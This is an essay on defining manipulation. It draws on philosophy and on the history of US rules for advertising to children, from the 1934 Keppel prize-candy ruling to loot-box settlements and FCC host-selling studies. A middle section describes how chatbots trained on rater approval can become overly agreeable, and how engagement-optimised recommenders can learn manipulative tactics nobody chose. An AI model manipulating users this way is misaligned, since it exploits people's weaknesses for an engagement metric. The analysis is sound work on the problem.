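# Defining manipulation by AI systems using the history of children's advertising rules

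## What manipulation means and why children's advertising became a test of it

Manipulation is influence on a person's choices that is illegitimate because of how it works. Philosophers usually place it between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option, but there is no agreed account of what it is. The lack of a definition has begun to matter in practice now that software holds conversations and chooses what people watch. Regulators of advertising to children have been trying to work one out, case by case, for about ninety years.

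Suppose a newspaper advertises a telephone line with a recorded report on skiing conditions, at $2 for the first minute and 45 cents for each minute after that. A skier reads the price, decides that the report is worth it and dials. In the early 1990s, actual television commercials featuring Santa Claus, Popeye and the Easter Bunny urged children to call lines with the same typical rates, talk to the character and receive prizes. The charges went onto their parents' telephone bills. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004) describes these commercials. Beales wrote it while running the consumer protection bureau of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising.

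Most people will call the ski line persuasion and the Santa line exploitation, but it is harder to say why. If the child who calls does hear a Santa and get a prize, the commercial may contain no false statement about the call. Nobody forced the child to dial, and many unobjectionable advertisements appeal to affection or excitement.

### Bypassing, tricking, pressing

Most philosophical accounts define manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

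Hardly anything fits a definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The model case is the subliminal advertising of popular legend, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink without thinking, but even subliminal advertising probably doesn't work that way. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. The child who rings Santa is reasoning too, and fairly well given what the child believes. Loosening the definition to cover any non-rational influence would include the candidate who wears a good suit to a job interview. The candidate hopes the suit will impress, even though one day's clothes are poor evidence of what a person is like, but few people would call that manipulation.

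Trickery accounts treat manipulation as a broader category than deception, one that includes planting unsuitable emotions or drawing attention to the wrong things as well as planting false beliefs. The philosopher Robert Noggle gave the view an influential form in 1996. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs, groundless suspicion and misplaced rage. But nagging is a standard example of manipulation, and it seems not to fit the view. When a teenager nags a parent for a new phone day after day, the parent knows exactly what the teenager wants and need not believe anything false. Defenders of the view also disagree about whose standards count. Some say manipulators must themselves think the reasons they offer are bad, while others say the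 reasons only have to be bad.

Nagging fits the pressure accounts of manipulation much better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent in 1986, described a doctor who lets a patient see that refusing a drug will cause displeasure. The patient is not convinced and could still refuse, but goes along to keep the doctor's goodwill. Iago is again the counterexample, since he exerts no pressure when he drops a handkerchief where it will feed Othello's jealousy. Most writers who favor pressure accounts claim only that pressure short of coercion is one way to manipulate, and the examples probably support no more than that.

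An obvious repair is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow did roughly this in 1978, defining it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. His definition covers more cases than either half does alone and describes the Santa commercial rather well, but it leaves open what the two halves have in common. Some philosophers now doubt that they have anything in common. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who shares some of that doubt, has argued that the law doesn't need a common element, and that an approximate definition is enough as long as it identifies the forms of manipulation that governments ought to regulate.

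### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that a single idea, hidden influence, is enough to define manipulation. Someone can change another person's decision by changing the options or by changing how that person understands them. Persuaders and coercers do this openly, so a person who hands over a wallet at gunpoint can explain why. A manipulator influences the decision without the target's knowledge, so the target cannot fully explain the choice afterwards.

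Susser and colleagues illustrate this with a drinker who loves martinis and ought not to have one. In one version, friends parade fine martinis in front of the drinker, who gives in. In the other, different friends plot to keep the drinker sober by posting articles online about alcohol and weight gain, knowing that the drinker will see them. The drinker does, and stays sober. Susser and colleagues count only the second group as manipulators because only their influence was covert, even though it was benign and the articles may have been accurate.

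Critics answer with cases of manipulation that isn't hidden, such as a blatant guilt trip, or an employee who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink in order to beat him to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that these are not manipulation. If the target cannot resist, the influence is coercion; if the target can resist but does not, the target has been persuaded by bad reasons. This is hard to accept for guilt trips, which most people would name among their first examples of manipulation. The reply also assumes that people who notice an influence can weigh it against other considerations and put up defences, but a five-year-old may notice the Santa commercial and still be unable to do either.

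Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden when the target either does not see it or does not understand how it works. The same commercial can therefore be hidden from a child but not from a parent watching with them. Their account applies less easily to the advertiser, because it requires the manipulator to intend the influence to be hidden, and a toy company that makes an ordinary commercial may not intend that.

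They also count an attempt as manipulation only if it succeeds, but call a practice manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to succeed. Such practices are hidden, exploit some weakness in how people decide, and are often aimed at particular individuals. Their clearest example comes from a 2017 newspaper report on a leaked Facebook document, which described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt insecure or worthless. Few of those teenagers would have known why they saw the advertisement then. Facebook denied offering such targeting.

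### Why children forced the question

Regulators could leave adults to judge most advertising for themselves. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) explained that it generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration, because ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. Sellers are also not responsible for every odd misreading. Bakers outside Denmark may sell Danish pastry, even though a few people may think it all comes from Denmark. In an earlier statement, on unfairness, the FTC wrote that it normally expects consumers to survey the alternatives and choose among them, so that the market corrects itself. This approach depends on buyers recognizing a sales pitch and trusting it less as a result.

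Children cannot be presumed to discount an advertiser's exaggerations. In a 1964 case against the toy maker Ideal, the FTC adopted a finding that children are "unqualified by age or experience" to expect that a claim might be exaggerated or untrue. The FTC also could not dismiss their misreadings as the mistakes of a few foolish viewers, because children are the audience for toy commercials. Regulators therefore had to decide what abilities an audience needs before it is fair to advertise to it.

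Psychologists who study children and advertising look for two abilities. The first is telling an advertisement from the programme, game or story around it. A child may do this from surface signs, such as a jingle or a change of pace, and still take the commercial for a friendly announcement about toys. The second is understanding what the advertisement is for. At a basic level, a child understands selling intent, which means knowing that the advertiser wants somebody to buy the product. A fuller understanding includes persuasive intent. The child then knows that the advertiser is trying to change what the audience believes or wants, and that one should therefore allow for bias in the message. Researchers call this kind of understanding persuasion knowledge, which covers how and why others try to influence people and how to respond. When applied to advertising, it is called advertising literacy.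 Researchers disagree about the ages at which children acquire each part.

Children who can't tell a programme from a commercial need a different remedy from children who can but don't know what commercials are for. A clear break between programme and commercial can help the first group, but it does little for the second.

### The American tests of deception and unfairness

US law forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the FTC applies a separate test to each adjective. Under the FTC statement of 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

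- there is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
- it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about the product.

The FTC does not have to show that a practice actually misled anyone. It looks at the impression the whole advertisement makes, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. It is enough that the advertisement would mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The FTC does not look for a separate harm, because it considers people injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception.

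The second condition changes with the audience. When a seller aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC considers its effect on a reasonable member of that group, whether the group is easier to mislead than most people, like children or the terminally ill, or harder, like doctors. For children, Beales describes this as the standpoint of "an ordinary child". One commercial showed a ballerina doll pirouetting unaided on one toe, which the real doll could not do. Another showed toy helicopters hovering in mid-air without showing the wires or the people working them. An adult might have guessed that these were special effects, but a child would expect the toys to do the same at home. According to Starek (1997), then an FTC commissioner, even a picture of a fully assembled helicopter can mislead by this standard, because a child may reasonably think the toy comes assembled.

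In all of these cases the child ends up with a false belief about a toy. It is less clear how the deception test applies to a completely accurate commercial whose purpose the child cannot understand.

A practice can, by contrast, be unfair without misleading anyone. Under the FTC statement of 1980, it must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. Congress put nearly the same test into the statute in 1994. The text, now in the U.S. Code (2018), also covers practices that are likely to cause such injury, and it bars the FTC from finding a practice unfair mainly on public policy grounds. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and emotional effects do not ordinarily count. A small loss to a great many people can be enough.

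The audience matters here because it affects which injuries people can reasonably avoid. Starek gives the example of a commercial in which a young child uses a hairdryer next to a basin full of water. Adults could do the same and take care, but children copy other children and often fail to see the danger, so they cannot reasonably avoid the injury.

The FTC applied this second test to the Santa commercials. It alleged that they were unfair because the parents, who had to pay, could not decline or control the charges. Its orders required each call to start with a recorded warning telling children without permission to hang up, and a short period in which they could do so for free. That was a sensible remedy for the bills, but the FTC's objection rested on the harm to parents and would have been much weaker if the calls had been free. On a process account of unfair influence, influence can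 be unfair because of how it works, whatever its effects, so someone who holds that account could object to the commercials even if the calls were free. The unfairness test is closer to an inclusive account, which requires both a flawed process and some harm or risk of harm.

### Messages that no person writes

In all these cases somebody wrote the script, whereas a chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program that takes the conversation so far and computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of human writing, including sales patter and flattery. Then people, or other models used in their place, compare or score its replies, and further training makes the kinds of reply that were rated well more likely. If the raters tend to like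 agreement, the model becomes more agreeable, even if nobody asked for that. The company can also add standing instructions and train the model on other signals, such as whether users write back. But no person writes the particular sentence a user receives, and perhaps nobody else reads it.

A recommender system chooses which videos or posts each user sees next, usually from material made by people. It typically predicts how likely the user is to click on, finish or share each candidate item, combines those predictions into a score, and shows the items that score highest. It then records what the user does and uses the record to improve its predictions. Tuning a system to raise clicks, replies, viewing time or return visits is called engagement optimisation. If some users watch for longer when sad clips follow one another after midnight, the system will tend to show them sad clips at that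 hour, although no employee chose the sequence or knows that it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar algorithm, which tries out content, layouts and notifications and keeps whatever raises the measure it is set to increase. Such a system could easily settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a designer had picked them.

AI researchers who propose their own definitions of manipulation also face the open question of whether software can be manipulative when no designer intended it to be. One answer is to require intent and conclude that the software does not manipulate anyone. Another is to drop intent altogether. Between these positions, Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the influencer does not attend to whether the method shows people any reasons for doing what they are steered towards. A related proposal faults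 designers who took too little care to keep the system from using such methods. The American tests avoid much of this difficulty because none of their elements concerns the seller's state of mind. In a deception case, intent serves mainly as evidence. If a seller meant an advertisement to convey a certain message, the FTC presumes that it was reasonable for consumers to take it that way.

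## The 1934 prize candy ruling and exploitation without deception

In the early 1930s American children could buy penny candy at a fixed price, which the trade called "straight goods", or as a gamble, which it called "break and take". A child buying break and take candy chose a piece, opened the wrapper and only then found out what it cost or whether it carried a prize. The FTC ordered one manufacturer, R. F. Keppel & Bro., to stop selling break and take packages. An appeals court overturned the order in 1933, but the Supreme Court restored it in *Federal Trade Commission v. R. F. Keppel & Bro., Inc.* (1934). The justices were willing to assume that nobody had deceived the children, so they needed another reason to uphold the order.

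### The candy and the odds

One of Keppel's boxes held 120 pieces at one cent each. Four had a cent hidden in the wrapper, so the children who picked those got their money back. Thompson (1933) noted for the appeals court in *R. F. Keppel & Bro. v. Federal Trade Commission* that all 120 looked identical. In another box of 200 pieces, a few had colored centers that won the buyer more candy or a set of pencils with a penholder and ruler. In a box of 60 pieces, each piece had its price on a slip hidden inside the wrapper. Ten pieces cost one cent, 10 cost two cents and 40 cost three cents. Shops near schools sold much of this candy to schoolchildren, and a display card on the counter explained the plan.

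The box of 60 brought in 150 cents (10 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 40 × 3), so the average price of a piece was 2.5 cents. A child who thought the three prices equally likely would have expected to pay 2 cents, and a child focused on the cheapest pieces would have hoped to pay less. The odds also changed as the box emptied. If the first ten pieces sold were the one-cent ones, the remaining fifty cost 2.8 cents on average, but a child who had just walked in could not know that.

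In the box of 120, one piece in thirty returned the buyer's cent, so buyers got back an average of a thirtieth of a cent per piece. But Keppel's pieces were smaller or of poorer quality than similarly priced candy sold without prizes. If they were worth over about 3 percent less, the average buyer was worse off. The Court did not say how much less they were worth.

To judge these offers, a buyer had to know how many pieces of each sort were in the box, work out an average, and compare it with what the same money would buy at a fixed price. Often the shop sold nothing to compare it with. Woolley, dissenting when the appeals court ruled for Keppel in *R. F. Keppel & Bro. v. Federal Trade Commission*, reviewed the trade's evidence. Children almost always chose the gamble when a shop also sold straight goods, which involved no chance, and many small shops had stopped stocking straight goods.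 More than half of the country's penny candy makers had switched to chance packages. One that refused lost 85 percent of its business. Another stopped selling them twice and resumed both times, the first time mainly because of "a howl set up by our salesmen".

### Unfair without a lie

At the time, the FTC Act prohibited "unfair methods of competition". Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive acts and practices in 1938. Keppel argued that its packages could not be an unfair method of competition because they deceived nobody and rivals were free to sell candy in the same way. The Supreme Court accepted both premises for the sake of argument and still ruled against Keppel.

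Part of the Court's reasoning was about competitors. It had already held, in a case about a hosiery firm that labelled cotton goods as wool, that a trader may not force rivals to choose between copying a dishonest practice and losing business. Many candy makers thought it wrong to encourage children to gamble, and Keppel's packages forced the same choice on them. The Court added that the law had long treated such gambling devices as contrary to public policy. But it also conceded that the FTC's role was not to protect merchants from troublesome competition or to censor their morals for its own sake. In the Court's view, this case went beyond that because the method was shown to "exploit consumers, children, who are unable to protect themselves".

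According to the opinion, the packages exploited children who were too young for "an intelligent judgment of the transaction" by leading them to buy candy that was worse than the straight goods they could have bought for a comparable price. The Court cited no evidence of how well children of different ages understood the odds, and seems to have regarded the point as obvious.

Woolley thought the sale was deceptive because the child believed it was getting a chance of something for nothing, when the maker had already recovered the cost of the prizes by skimping on the candy. This would be a respectable argument under the modern deception test, since an ordinary child might well have that false belief. But if the display card had said in large letters that the pieces were smaller than usual, an adult would have had most of what was needed to decide. A seven-year-old who could not weigh a one-in-thirty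 chance of a prize against a slightly smaller chocolate would have been hardly better off. Even full disclosure would therefore leave something for a theory of exploitation to explain.

A defender of the packages could reply that the children were paying for the fun of the gamble as well as for the candy. Adults who buy lottery tickets also lose on average, and most people would not call every lottery ticket a swindle. This defense works well for buyers who have some idea of what the fun costs, but it is much weaker for the children in this case if the Court was right about what they could understand.

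Later courts gave more weight to the gambling. In *Federal Trade Commission v. F. A. Martoccio Co.*, Stone (1937), writing for another appeals court, considered a candy maker's game in which a buyer paid five cents, uncovered a number on a card, and received at least a bar worth five cents, or with luck a quarter-pound or half-pound bar. The company argued that it exploited nobody because every buyer got full value, but the court upheld the FTC's order. It reasoned that removing the risk of loss made the game more tempting, and that the poor quality of Keppel's candy had not been essential to the earlier ruling. By the time of *Marco Sales Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1971), the FTC was pursuing punch-card lotteries with prizes such as electric blankets, and the judges remarked that the original case had involved a lottery aimed at children.

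*Keppel* was at least as much a ruling against gambling as a ruling about children. The gambling rationale is not much help in defining manipulation, because it rests on a public policy against one device. It has also been weaker in law since 1994, when Congress limited the role of public policy. The Court's description of the children's bargain, however, can be applied to other methods of selling.

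### Leaving unfairness undefined

The Court thought a comprehensive definition of unfair methods unnecessary, "even if it were possible", and left courts to work out the meaning case by case. It also would not let the FTC ban every unethical practice regardless of its consequences.

Congress deliberately left unfair practices undefined when it drafted the act in 1914. A manufacturers' representative told the Senate committee that if the law listed twenty unfair practices, people would invent others. Members of the House made the same argument and said that trying to define them all would be endless. Break and take candy seems to support their view, since a list of the frauds known in 1914 might easily have left it out.

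The committee's argument is a strong one against listing forbidden techniques, but not against a definition that describes what makes a technique wrong and leaves open which techniques qualify, as the three-part unfairness test of 1980 does. Without a definition, a seller can't tell in advance where the line is, and a regulator has to win a case before anyone knows whether a practice crosses it. By the time the Court ruled on Keppel's packages, forty or more manufacturers were using the method and many complaints were waiting for the outcome. An agency with a vague power can also be tempted to go further than the public will accept, which is roughly what happened when the FTC proposed in 1978 to ban some television advertising to children.

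### Cooking, telephone bills and cigarettes

The FTC's later unfairness cases kept the idea that a seller may not profit from what children cannot judge, but they involved different injuries. In 1977 the FTC challenged a commercial for Uncle Ben's Rice that showed a young child cooking at a stove with no adult present. A year later it challenged a commercial for a doll with washable hair that showed a girl of six or seven with a hairdryer. In both cases the FTC was concerned about physical injury rather than a bad bargain.

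The Santa and Popeye telephone lines of the early 1990s again involved money. The caller enjoyed the call but somebody else received the bill, so even a child who understood the price had little reason to care about it. Beales recounts that the FTC later banned advertisements for such lines to children under 12, except for genuine educational services. Advertisements aimed at those aged 12 to 17 had to make clear that the caller needed a parent's permission.

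The FTC's case against Joe Camel, the cartoon camel in R. J. Reynolds's cigarette advertising, could have settled the harder question of whether appealing imagery can be unfair because of whom it attracts. Cigarettes are legal for adults, and a drawing of a camel contains no false claim about them. The FTC argued that the campaign was unfair, relying on studies of its effect on the under-age market. But in 1998 the company accepted a ban on cartoon characters in tobacco advertising as part of a settlement with the states, and the FTC dropped the case as moot before Reynolds had presented its defence, so nobody ruled on the question.

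According to Beales, the FTC's successful cases, including those about deceptive toy commercials, all involved practices that parents could not generally prevent or control, and might not know of until the damage was done. He contrasts these with commercials for sugared cereal, which parents can keep from young children by choosing commercial-free channels, videotapes or recordings. This explains the FTC's wins well, but it is less useful for explaining what was wrong with the selling, because a parent's ability to switch off a commercial does not determine whether it is fair to the children who see it.

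### Fortnite and Genshin Impact

Children can now spend hundreds of dollars at home through video games. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million in two settlements with the FTC, with $275 million as a penalty over children's privacy and $245 million for refunds. The FTC alleged that the game's confusing buttons led players to buy things by accident, for example while trying to preview an item. It also alleged that Epic had for a time let children buy virtual currency on a stored card without the cardholder's approval. The FTC began sending refunds in December 2024. These purchases resemble the Santa calls more than the candy, because the main problem was that the person paying had not agreed to pay.

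The case over Genshin Impact, a free fantasy game whose publisher trades as HoYoverse, is much closer to *Keppel*. The game earns most of its money from loot boxes, mystery prizes that players pay for before seeing what they have won. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), filed for the FTC, each box cost $2 to $3 and had a 0.3 percent chance of containing the hero advertised on the current banner. A player who opened 90 boxes was certain to get a top-rated hero, but half the time it was not the advertised one. Getting the advertised hero could take up to 180 boxes and cost $360 to $540.

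The average can be worked out from the game's own figures, as it can for the box of 60 candies. With the guarantee included, a box had a 1.6 percent chance of yielding a top-rated hero, or an average of one in every 62.5 boxes. The first top-rated hero was the advertised one half the time, and if it wasn't, the next one was certain to be. A player therefore needed an average of 1.5 top-rated heroes to get the advertised one, which comes to about 94 boxes, or roughly $190 to $280. A player also had to turn dollars into Genesis Crystals, crystals into Primogems, and Primogems into the tokens that opened a box. A box cost 160 Primogems, and the $99.99 bundle described in Push Square's *Genshin Impact Players Must Verify Their Age* (2025) contained 6,480 crystals, enough for 40 boxes with 80 crystals left over.

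Unlike the Court in *Keppel*, the Department of Justice did allege deception. Advertisements promised a "huge drop-rate boost" when the hero was simply available for only a few weeks. HoYoverse also paid a YouTube star popular with children more than $100,000 for two short promotional videos, and a resulting video included a faked win. But the Department also alleged, in two further counts, unfairness to children and teenagers in particular. One count concerned the layers of currency. The other concerned the promotion and sale of the loot boxes, on the ground that young players are more impulsive than adults, worse at working out what they are spending, and especially drawn to unpredictable rewards.

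All five commissioners voted to bring the case, but two dissented from both unfairness counts. *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) compared loot boxes to packs of baseball cards. Ferguson argued that parents could easily avoid the losses by keeping their credit cards to themselves or using the device's parental controls, and that no FTC precedent made marketing illegal for being "too enticing". He left open whether selling virtual slot machines to children could be unfair, but he wanted strong evidence of injury first.

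In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter Regarding United States v. Cognosphere*, Slaughter (2025) considered *Keppel* a precedent and called the candy packages "a strikingly robust analogy." She urged the FTC to consider also charging loot boxes as an unfair method of competition, since they may keep players from moving to rival games.

Ferguson is right that *Keppel* does not forbid enticing children. Keppel's candy was enticing and also worse than what the same money bought elsewhere. It is hard to say whether loot boxes are a worse bargain in the same sense, because HoYoverse sold the featured heroes only through loot boxes and there was no fixed price to compare. The Department of Justice pointed out that many games succeed without loot boxes and that HoYoverse could have priced its goods openly. This shows that a better offer was possible, but not how much better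 it would have been.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided the question. HoYoverse agreed to pay $20 million without admitting the allegations, many of which it called inaccurate in a statement published by Bleeding Cool. The *Stipulation for Entry of Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025) requires a parent's consent before players under 16 can spend real money in HoYoverse's games, and the parent must first see the odds and the range of possible total costs. The company must also show those figures to players and let them buy loot boxes directly with money. The complaint alleged unfairness to 16- and 17-year-olds as well, but the parental consent rule does not cover them.

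In May 2025 HoYoverse began checking the ages of American players, who can now buy a chance at a prize for a price in dollars, according to DBLTAP's *Genshin Impact Shows Real Pull Prices, Require Age Verification in US*. Ferguson was chair of the FTC by then, and *FTC Outlines Focus on Parental Rights at Child Online Safety Workshop* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that the agency's leaders were stressing parents' control over what children do online. The FTC's leaders may soon have to return to the unfairness argument. In May 2026 two advocacy groups, Fairplay and NCOSE (2026), asked the FTC to investigate Roblox, a games platform popular with children, over its virtual currencies, loot boxes and other sales techniques. They argue that marketing these currencies and virtual goods to children is unfair.

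### A worse bargain and an incapacity to judge it

Under the criterion in *Keppel*, a seller exploits buyers by using their inability to judge a bargain to get them to accept a worse one. The bargain must be worse, and the buyers must be unable to judge it. Shops sell overpriced candy to adults every day without exploiting them, and a child who can't do the arithmetic loses nothing if the price is fair. The inability must also contribute to the sale, which it does not if children who fully understood the odds would have bought the same candy just as often. Deciding whether a bargain is worse requires a comparison, ideally with what the same money would buy from a seller who did not use the method.

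This criterion does not mention parents, and the Court never asked whether they could have withheld their children's pennies. Under the 1980 test, that question can decide a case, because a loss that a parent could easily have prevented counts as one that consumers could reasonably have avoided. But parents can make up for a child's poor judgment only if they know what the child is buying and can stop the purchase. A parent who lets a child use a card in a free game may know no more about the odds than the child does, so it makes sense that the Genshin Impact order requires disclosure before consent. Even an informed parent who prevents the loss does not change how the offer works on the child.

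The criterion doesn't cover the rice commercial, where the danger was a burn, or the five-cent candy bar, which was always worth five cents. It also doesn't cover a toy that is worth its price, even if the child who begged for it didn't know the commercial was meant to sell it.

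## Television rules that kept advertisements apart from programmes

In February 1970 Action for Children's Television (ACT), a non-profit group in Massachusetts, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, to ban all sponsorship and commercials from children's programmes. It also wanted performers on these programmes to stop mentioning brands, and every station to carry at least 14 hours of children's programmes a week. ACT objected to the advertising whether or not the toys and cereals were a bad bargain, as the candy in *Keppel* was.

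The FCC invited comments and received more than 100,000. Broadcasters, who mostly opposed the petition, began to reform themselves while it was pending. The D.C. Circuit appeals court recounts the history in *Action for Children's Television v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), its ruling on the outcome. The National Association of Broadcasters, to which almost all stations belonged, had allowed 16 minutes of advertising and other non-programme material per hour of children's television, and voted in 1972 to cut this to 12. In June 1974, after its officials had met privately with the FCC's chairman, it agreed to a limit of nine and a half minutes at weekends by 1976, and 12 on weekdays. It also agreed to put an "appropriate device" between programmes and advertisements and to restrict host selling, in which a programme's own character or presenter advertises to that programme's child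 audience.

In a policy statement that October, the FCC refused to ban commercials, because they paid for the programmes and a ban would probably leave children with fewer or worse programmes. But it accepted that children are much more trusting of sales pitches than adults are, and that very young children do not understand that a commercial is meant to sell something. It expected stations to keep advertising time low and to separate commercials clearly from programmes.

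According to *Children's Television*, an online history, the FCC objected to host selling because weaving the commercial into the programme left children unable to tell the two apart, and because the practice took unfair advantage of children's trust in the characters.

A commercial in which Fred Flintstone sells cereal during *The Flintstones* may confuse children about where the programme ends, and it may also take advantage of their trust in Fred. These two problems call for different remedies. A clear enough announcement that a commercial is starting solves the confusion, but it may do nothing about the trust, since a child can know that this is a commercial and still take Fred's word about the cereal.

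### Minutes, and programmes that count as commercials

Limits on advertising time address neither objection directly. The best argument for them is that repeated advertising may wear down children's defenses. Kunkel (1984), in *Children's understanding of television advertising*, describes a study in which researchers asked boys in first, third and fifth grade what they wanted for Christmas, in early November and again just before the holiday. In November, the boys who best understood and most distrusted commercials chose fewer toys advertised on television than the others did. By late December, they chose as many as the others. Kunkel attributes the change to the barrage of toy commercials in between, though friends who wanted the same toys may also have influenced the boys.

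An antitrust suit forced the broadcasters' association to abandon its voluntary advertising code, and in 1984 the FCC dropped its own guidelines on advertising time. According to a later ruling, also called *Action for Children's Television v. F.C.C*, the FCC had already found that the video market as a whole was not clearly failing children. The FCC also lifted its prohibition on programmes built around products, and toy companies and broadcasters soon produced many cartoons about toys.

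By the end of the decade Congress wanted to restore the limits. The record of a hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Children's Television* (1989), includes ACT's log of one Boston station that ran about 14 minutes of commercials in each of three consecutive afternoon hours. The subcommittee's chairman compared this with adult prime time, which had no more than 8 minutes an hour. One station proves little about the country, but the three national networks had also supplied figures. Before 1984 all three had kept to nine and a half minutes an hour at weekends, and two now ran as many as 11.

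The Children's Television Act of 1990 limited advertising in children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays. The weekend limit was a minute higher than the one the industry had once accepted voluntarily. The FCC's *Commercial limits in children's programs*, the rule that put the act into effect, covers only programmes made primarily for children of 12 and under, but children also watch many other programmes. In the early 1980s, the average adventure programme for adults had 3.3 million viewers aged 2 to 11.

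The FCC's *Commercial Limits in Children's Programming* (2003) defines a programme-length commercial as a programme during which a station airs an advertisement for a product associated with that programme. If a cartoon about a family of dolls contains one 30-second commercial for the dolls, the FCC counts the entire half hour as advertising, which puts the station far over its advertising limit. A commercial for an unrelated cereal has the same effect if it promotes the fact that the box contains a toy from the programme.

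This definition is easy to apply, but it doesn't restrict a cartoon's content. A station can show a half-hour cartoon about characters sold as toys, and the FCC will treat it as an ordinary programme as long as no advertisements for those toys air during it.

### "We'll be right back after these messages"

The networks separated programmes from commercials with announcements lasting about five seconds. In 1979 Edward Palmer and Cynthia McDowell tested whether these helped children tell the two apart, in an experiment that Kunkel reviews. They showed two Saturday morning programmes to children aged about five to seven. Three groups each saw one network's separators, and a fourth saw none. The researchers stopped the tape at set points and asked the children whether they had just seen part of the show or a commercial. The children who saw no separators did as well as the others or better. On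 average, the children identified commercials correctly 64 percent of the time in one programme and 55 percent in the other, while guessing would have given about 50 percent.

In 1983 M. Ballard-Campbell found much the same with boys aged four, six and eight. The four-year-olds were right 55 percent of the time, the six-year-olds 65 percent and the eight-year-olds 71 percent, with or without a network separator. Ballard-Campbell also made a new separator, in which a red stop sign appeared while a voice told the children to get ready for a commercial. After the commercial, a green "go" sign appeared and the voice said it was over. With this separator, the figures were 76, 80 and 91 percent.

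So separation can work, but the networks were doing it badly. Kunkel points out in an encyclopedia article, *Children and Advertising*, that many of their separators featured characters from the programme. To a child, these must have looked like more of the programme. Wording matters too. In a 1977 study cited in the same article, fewer than one in four children between kindergarten and second grade understood "some assembly required", while more than twice as many understood "you have to put it together".

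Most four-year-olds could learn from a stop sign that a commercial was coming, but there is little evidence that they knew what a commercial was for. After each of two toy commercials, Ballard-Campbell also asked the boys what the commercial most wanted them to do, and offered pictures of a child buying the toy with a parent, playing with it, or watching television. Only 13 percent of the four-year-olds chose the buying picture both times, about what random pointing would produce, compared with 33 percent of the six-year-olds and 80 percent of the eight-year-olds. The test may be somewhat harsh, because playing with the toy is also a reasonable answer.

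A separator also works only when the advertisement is distinct from the content around it. *Restricting the Marketing of Junk Food to Children* (Campbell, 2006) describes Neopets, a website where children looked after virtual pets. They could play games in the site's McDonald's shop to win French fries for the pet. The game was the advertisement, so there was no break in which to put an announcement. The FCC did extend separation to some websites. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commercial limits in children's programs* (2014), a cable operator may display a web address during a children's programme only if the site has substantial non-commercial content and clearly labels which parts are commercial.

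### Fred Flintstone and the Smurfs

Hardly anyone had studied host selling while the broadcasters' code restricted it. When the code ended, the three networks kept their own bans, but some independent stations began to run host-selling commercials. Kunkel then tested their effects in an experiment for a doctoral dissertation, later published as *Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials* (1988).

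The 152 children came from seven schools and day care centers around Los Angeles. About half were four or five years old, and the rest were seven or eight. Each child watched an 11-minute Flintstones or Smurfs cartoon, a standard network separator and a 30-second cereal commercial featuring one of the same two casts. In the host-selling condition, the cartoon and commercial featured the same characters. In the other condition, Kunkel swapped the commercials, so the Smurfs sold their cereal after a Flintstones cartoon and the Flintstones sold theirs after a Smurfs cartoon. Both groups therefore saw the same material in different combinations.

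Kunkel measured recognition in two ways. Interviewers first gave each child four photographs from the cartoon and one from the commercial, and asked the child to retell the story with them. A child passed by leaving out the commercial and showing that this was deliberate. Later they held up the photograph of the commercial and asked whether it was part of the show, a commercial or something else. They also asked how much the child would like the cereal, and whether the child would ask for it at the shop.

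| Measure | Age | Different characters | Same characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the commercial out of the story | 4–5 | 31% | 24% |
| | 7–8 | 64% | 42% |
| Called it a commercial when asked | 4–5 | 91% | 76% |
| | 7–8 | 97% | 85% |
| Liking for the cereal (1 to 5) | 4–5 | 4.94 | 4.57 |
| | 7–8 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ask for it (1 to 4) | 4–5 | 3.82 | 3.68 |
| | 7–8 | 3.18 | 3.66 |

Host selling made the commercial harder to recognize on both measures. Kunkel had expected this only in the younger children, but the older ones were affected at least as much. Many children who included the commercial in the story could still call it a commercial when asked, often explaining that "they told you about cereal". Kunkel suggests that they had learned to use the word for anything with a product in it, without fully understanding that a commercial is separate from the story.

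The older children also liked the cereal more, and were more willing to ask for it, when the cartoon's own characters sold it, but the younger children did not show this effect. This could mean that host selling persuades only children old enough to have some resistance to overcome. It could also be an artifact of the scale, since the younger children rated the cereal 4.94 out of 5 without host selling, so their ratings could hardly rise. When the children had to choose one of three cereals, host selling made little difference in either age group.

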